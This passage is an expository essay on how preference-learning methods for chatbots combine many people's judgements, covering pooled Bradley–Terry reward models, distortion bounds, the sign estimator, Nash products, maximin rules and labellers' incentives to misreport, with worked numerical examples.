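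The obvious objection is that people can notice a difference without caring about it. A doctor may see ten grades of quality between two medical answers where a patient sees two, but the patient bears the consequences of the advice. People also gain influence just by concentrating, which is why Cal's tiredness could change which version won.

A defender of Edgeworth could answer that the unit should be the smallest difference a person can feel in their own life under good conditions, so that tiredness would not affect it. That version is more plausible, but it doesn't justify adding Bradley–Terry scores across people, because those scores come from people judging text quickly and often on behalf of others. A developer can still use the same choices to find how much weight each person gives an error, and then set the unit by one of the other rules.

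### What each scale treats as equal

The last two columns apply each rule to S, P and Q.

| Scale | What it treats as equal between people | k | Version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | The gap between two chosen outcomes, such as death and full health, or here a serious error and a perfect answer | 5 | Q |
| Money | A dollar | 1 | P |
| Money corrected for income, if Ben earns half as much as Ana | A dollar to people with the same income | 2.46 | Q |
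| Equal range | The gap between a person's best and worst options | 2 | Q, or P if R is on the list |
| Equal range over undominated options | The gap between a person's best and worst undominated options | 1.67 | Tie |
| Equal variance | The spread of a person's values over the options | 1.99 | Q, or P if R is on the list |
| Weights that sum to one | A move from worst to best on every feature at once | 2.14 | Q, or P if the survey covers 30 refusals |
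| Choice noise | A difference that a person detects 75 per cent of the time | 1 | P |

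## Combining many people into one reward

Few developers choose a common scale before combining people's judgements. Most pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model, so how disagreements are resolved depends on the fitting procedure.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

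When the model fits best, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

Suppose 60 per cent of users share Ana's values, 40 per cent share Ben's, and everyone always picks the version they prefer. Both groups prefer P and Q to the present version, S. The developer then adds version U, which avoids 7 needless refusals per 1,000 answers and changes nothing else. Ana's group ranks U below both P and Q. Ben's group ranks U below Q, which avoids 10 refusals, and above P, which they value as much as avoiding 4.

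| | Wins against S | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against U | Borda count without U | Borda count with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | – | 60% | 60% | 80% | 73% |
| Q | 100% | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| U | 100% | 40% | 0% | – | – | 47% |
| S | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding U changes the highest-scoring response from P to Q. Everyone prefers Q to U, so U only adds to Q's wins. The response that a pooled reward model scores highest can therefore depend on which other responses the developer generated for comparison.

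Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is the average of an option's percentile in each person's own ranking. Pooling therefore also normalises people's preferences, keeping their rankings but dropping the distances between options. The resulting order matches the order of average utility if people's differences from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. The two orders can differ if one option matters enormously to a few people. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which harms the poorer students much more than it benefits the majority. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the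 most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of choices favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern. Fitting it would require A's score to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair. A larger model does not solve this. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model that distinguishes more responses loses less information about each one but can expose more of these cycles.

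### A mild majority and a firm minority

Pooling can favour the wrong option even when there are only two. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which most people mildly favour a change and the rest strongly oppose it. Suppose a new answer is better than the old one by 1 for 70 per cent of people and worse by 3 for the other 30 per cent. The average gain is

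0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a supporter picks the new answer 73.1 per cent of the time and an opponent picks it 4.7 per cent of the time. The pooled choice rate is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

The fitted reward gap is log(0.526 / 0.474) = 0.10. Because the gap is positive, training favours the new answer even though that answer lowers average utility.

This would still happen if the opponents lost 3,000 instead of 3. Each supporter is 23.1 percentage points more likely to choose the new answer than someone choosing at random. Supporters make up 70 per cent of the group, so they raise the pooled rate by 16.2 points. An opponent's chance of choosing the new answer can fall by at most 50 points, from 50 per cent to zero, so the 30 per cent who are opponents can lower the pooled rate by at most 15 points.

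Aouad and colleagues derive a more general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model's feature weights are proportional to a weighted average of individual people's feature weights. Each person's weight in that average is their mean value of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing the first of two responses. For a single pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, 0.20 for someone with a gap of 1 and 0.05 for someone with a gap of 3.

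Under the paper's formula, the discount for very strong preferences is roughly in proportion to their strength, so influence levels off instead of disappearing. The paper's conclusion that the people who care most are ignored in the limit therefore goes too far. A person whose preferences are ten times as strong as those of someone with typical gaps of about 1 has about twice that person's influence.

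Whether this discount is a fault depends on what the −3 measures. It means only that the opponents would reject the new answer 95 per cent of the time, and they could reject a spelling mistake as consistently as dangerous advice. The average of −0.2 is the right target only if choice noise is a fair common scale for comparing people's preferences, which the methods below that try to recover the average assume.

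### What winners alone cannot reveal

In a second population, the new answer is better by 0.10 for everyone, and its choice rate is also 52.6 per cent. The new answer lowers average utility in the first population and raises it in the second. But if each anonymous person makes one choice, the two populations produce the same data, so no method that uses only these choices can be right about both.

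Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly this problem can be. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β, the same for everyone, sets how consistently people choose. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

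(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of choices. For some populations, no method can then get more than about 39 per cent of the achievable average utility. The guarantee gets worse as choices become more consistent because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

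The formula comes from the shape of the choice curve. A small utility gap shifts the choice rate more per unit of utility than a large gap does. The bound is the ratio of these two slopes, so the worst cases are those where many people mildly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other.

| Method | Distortion for large β, with no limit on how far training can move the system | Distortion if the system must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
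|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, or direct preference optimization | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β / 2 | About β / 2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β / 2 | About β / 2 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a system, which may mix several answers at random, whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other system the developer could train. Such a system has the best worst-case win rate against the others, but it can still get a particular case wrong. In the 70/30 population, it always gives the new answer because that answer wins 52.6 per cent of comparisons.

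Asking each person more questions does not improve the guarantee for either method, because neither uses information about who made which choice. Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes. The bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't show how much utility is lost in practice when people's choices are pooled.

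### Recovering the average with an extra assumption

#### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix called the sign estimator, which replaces the logistic loss with a count of the individual choices that disagree with the scores. Minimizing this count gives scores that match the majority on every pair, if a single set of scores can do so.

The majority is a good guide to the average if people differ from the average symmetrically, so that for everyone who values an option more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. In that case the sign estimator recovers the order of the average utilities, while ordinary pooled training can still get it wrong. Many economic models of choice assume a normal distribution of preferences, which is symmetric. The 70/30 population is asymmetric, with supporters 1.2 above the average and opponents 2.8 below it,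 so the sign estimator also picks the new answer.

The researchers tested the method on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real people's answers to about 500 questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and asked how likely that person was to prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs. They then fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated those utilities as the true ones. Ordinary pooled training disagreed with the population average on 11.6 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8.2 per cent. When the researchers multiplied the variance between people by twelve, the disagreement rates rose to 18.2 and 11.2 per cent, respectively.

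These simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can work without it. But one small language model produced all their preferences, and real people's disagreements could be less symmetric. The estimated weights were also still far from the true average, at an angle of about 42 degrees, compared with 63 for ordinary training (90 would mean they were unrelated). The proven rate implies that halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

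#### Response times

A developer who records how long people take to choose can distinguish the two populations that produced identical choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. As in Sawarni and colleagues' model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary, which here is b for one option and −b for the other. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the utility gap between the options, with random noise. The choices alone, without the times, follow the Bradley–Terry model.

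Someone who reaches the boundary in a short time t was probably moving at a speed of about b / t. The estimator therefore turns a fast choice into a large number, positive or negative depending on the option chosen, and a slow choice into a number near zero. Echenique and colleagues prove that when b is known, the average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the population's average utility gap, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. They also show how to estimate b from the same data. In the 70/30 population, the method would recover the average gap of −0.2 because the opponents would decide in about a third less time than the supporters.

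The main condition is that everyone has the same boundary, meaning the amount of evidence they need before choosing. A cautious person needs more evidence, which makes them slower and more consistent, and the estimator would wrongly treat both as information about what they value. Reading time also has to be subtracted from the measured response time. Both problems are likely to be serious for chatbot responses, which vary in length and difficulty, though the paper discusses adjustments for them.

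The method did well on simulated data and on real choices between receiving money sooner or later, where an estimator that used only choices remained biased. Neither test involved chatbot responses, and standard preference datasets do not record response times. Kaufmann and colleagues had response times for real chatbot comparisons and found that the times did not help.

#### Finding the disagreements

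Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a range of scores for each response rather than trying to recover the average. Their method, distributional preference learning, produces a wide range where judgements conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which criterion had been used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving such a response. Ranking responses by the low end of their predicted ranges reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

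This caution makes sense when the low scores are warnings of harm. If they come from a group that dislikes a harmless opinion, the same rule gives that group something close to a veto.

### Multiplying gains or protecting the worst-off

If the developer records who made each comparison, they can fit separate rewards and then choose a rule for combining them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, do this for known groups, which they call parties, and analyse three rules: adding the parties' utilities, multiplying them, and maximising the lowest one. In one of their examples, two parties of equal size rank three options in opposite orders:

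| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pooled choices split evenly on every pair, so they give a reward model no basis for ranking the compromise, B, above the other options. Multiplying the parties' utilities or maximising the utility of the worst-off party selects B, but adding the utilities does not. Keeping the parties' rewards separate therefore leads to B only if the rule for combining them favours compromise.

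#### The Nash product

The Nash product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. For each option, the developer multiplies together people's gains over a baseline, here the current version S, then picks the option with the largest product.

| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product | Product if Ben's unit changes by a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 4 | 80 | 400 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 100 | 500 |

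Q has the larger product whatever unit is used for Ben's gains, because changing the unit multiplies both products by the same amount. The developer therefore doesn't need to know k, how much Ben minds a refusal compared with Ana. Only proportional changes matter, and moving from P to Q halves Ana's gain but multiplies Ben's by 2.5. The developer could get a slightly larger product, 107, by using P in a third of conversations and Q in the rest, which gives Ana 13.3 and Ben 8.

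However, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is having no assistant. Ana has other sources of advice, so she finds this as good as S, but Ben has none and finds it worse than S by 100 refusals. P then scores 20 × 104 = 2,080 and Q scores 10 × 110 = 1,100, so P wins. Ben loses the version he prefers because he depends more on the assistant. Two people might bargain this way, but Ben's dependence is a poor reason for a developer to favour Ana.

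The product can also give a lot of influence to someone who gains almost nothing. If one person's gain falls from 1 to 0.1, the product falls even if three other people's gains double. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer must include the baseline's responses in the comparisons to measure each person's gain.

#### The worst-off person

A developer can instead choose the version that is best for whoever is worst off. This requires comparing people's levels of utility. If we measure utility in refusals and set S to zero for both people, the worse-off person has 4 under P and 10 under Q, so Q is better. If we measure it in errors, the worse-off person has 1 under P and 0.5 under Q, so P is better. Adding up utilities gave the opposite results, with P better in refusals and Q better in errors.

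Starting levels matter too, although they made no difference to sums. If Ana has a chronic illness that puts her 30 refusals below Ben under S, her level is −10 under P and −20 under Q, so she is the worst-off person either way and P is better. Comparisons between chatbot versions would not reveal this difference in starting levels, but the developer needs to know only who is worse off, not by how much.

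A softer rule maximises total utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this is the same as maximising a weighted total in which people who would otherwise fall below the minimum get extra weight. They applied the rule to 2,387 annotators' preferences between chatbot responses. Maximising total utility and pooled training each left some annotators worse off than choosing responses at random would have. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented this but lowered average utility, and most of that loss came from meeting the minimum for a small number of people. The developer can check a minimum such as "no worse than S" against each person's own preferences, but adding up utility across people still requires a common scale.

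### Giving people different answers

A developer could avoid the conflict by fitting personal weights to each person's choices, then giving Ana version P and Ben version Q. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) illustrates the benefit with two equally large groups that prefer different responses. Each group values its favourite response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite gives an average of 1.

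Groups often overlap, but someone who belongs to more than one, such as a nurse over 65, can receive only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues' method learns from one comparison per person and gives every group on a list the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, the group gets close to its best possible result.

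The researchers tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93 per cent of the utility its own best single policy would have provided, compared with 78 per cent under Nash learning. But if group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case guarantee can be no better than the one for a single shared policy.

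Personal models also leave open how to combine preferences when people share an outcome. A hospital may have to choose one assistant for all its patients, and a kidney exchange has to choose one set of swaps.

### When exaggeration pays

People have a reason to exaggerate if reporting a stronger preference gives them more influence. Ben, for example, could multiply all his values by 10 to make Q win. Ana could respond by exaggerating how bad errors are, and the reports would soon be poor evidence of what either person values.

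People can also gain by inventing a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two labellers each care about only one feature of a response, and each about a different one. Response A provides 0.5 of each feature, while response B provides 0.75 of the first labeller's feature and none of the second's.

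| | Value to labeller 1 | Value to labeller 2 | True total | Total if labeller 1 claims to dislike the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the result from A to B, so labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a rule from Zhong and colleagues' work that adds up separately learned rewards. They prove that a single dishonest labeller can reduce total utility almost to zero under this rule in the worst case. They also show that people can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects the worst-off group.

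Collecting only winners doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the first example, without version U, P had a Borda count of 80 per cent and Q had 70 per cent. If Ben's group pretends to prefer S to P, P wins only 60 per cent of its comparisons with S. P's Borda count then falls to 60 per cent, so Q wins.

#### What honest reporting costs

A method is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, or 1 per cent with 100 labellers. The proof uses a classic voting result that strategy-proof rules either let one fixed person decide or choose between two options fixed in advance.

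One proposal for limiting the benefit of lying is to use the median of people's weights on each feature. If three people's weights on an error are 4, 12 and 20, the median is 12. If the third person claims a weight of 1,000, the median stays at 12, while the average rises from 12 to 339. Lying can still help a little because the developer has to estimate the weights from people's choices, but it helps less as people answer more questions.

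The guarantee assumes that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently. That removes the trade-off between P and Q, because the developer would then reduce both errors and refusals as far as possible. The result is also good only if the median is close to the average. In the 70/30 population, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many people take part.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules that avoid exaggeration by using only the direction of each person's preference. For example, a developer can decide each question by majority vote or by following one person chosen at random. In the 70/30 population, following a random person gives the new answer 70 per cent of the time, for an average utility of −0.14, compared with 0 for keeping the old answer. The loss has no upper limit, because it grows with the strength of the opponents' preferences. On four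 real datasets, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, following a random person lost only a limited share of the achievable utility. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength.

They also show that pooled training can have the same effect as following a random labeller. This requires the system to choose between two responses at random, with probabilities set by their reward scores, and to face the same mix of questions as in training. Under these conditions, labellers who always choose what they prefer gain nothing by lying. The Borda example is consistent with this result because the developer there always used the version with the highest score. Training a chatbot harder towards high scores moves it closer to the Borda example.

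Payments can encourage honesty while still taking into account how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that groups can gain by misreporting their preferences when a developer fine-tunes a language model for several of them, and proposes a payment scheme that makes honesty the best strategy. In the standard version of such a scheme, people whose reports change the result pay the amount that the others lose. Suppose Ana would pay 1 dollar more for P than for Q, and Ben would pay 60 cents more for Q than for P. If both are honest, P wins and Ana pays 60 cents. If Ben exaggerates enough to make Q win, he pays 1 dollar for something worth 60 cents to him. However, like any method that adds up what people would pay, the scheme favours richer people.
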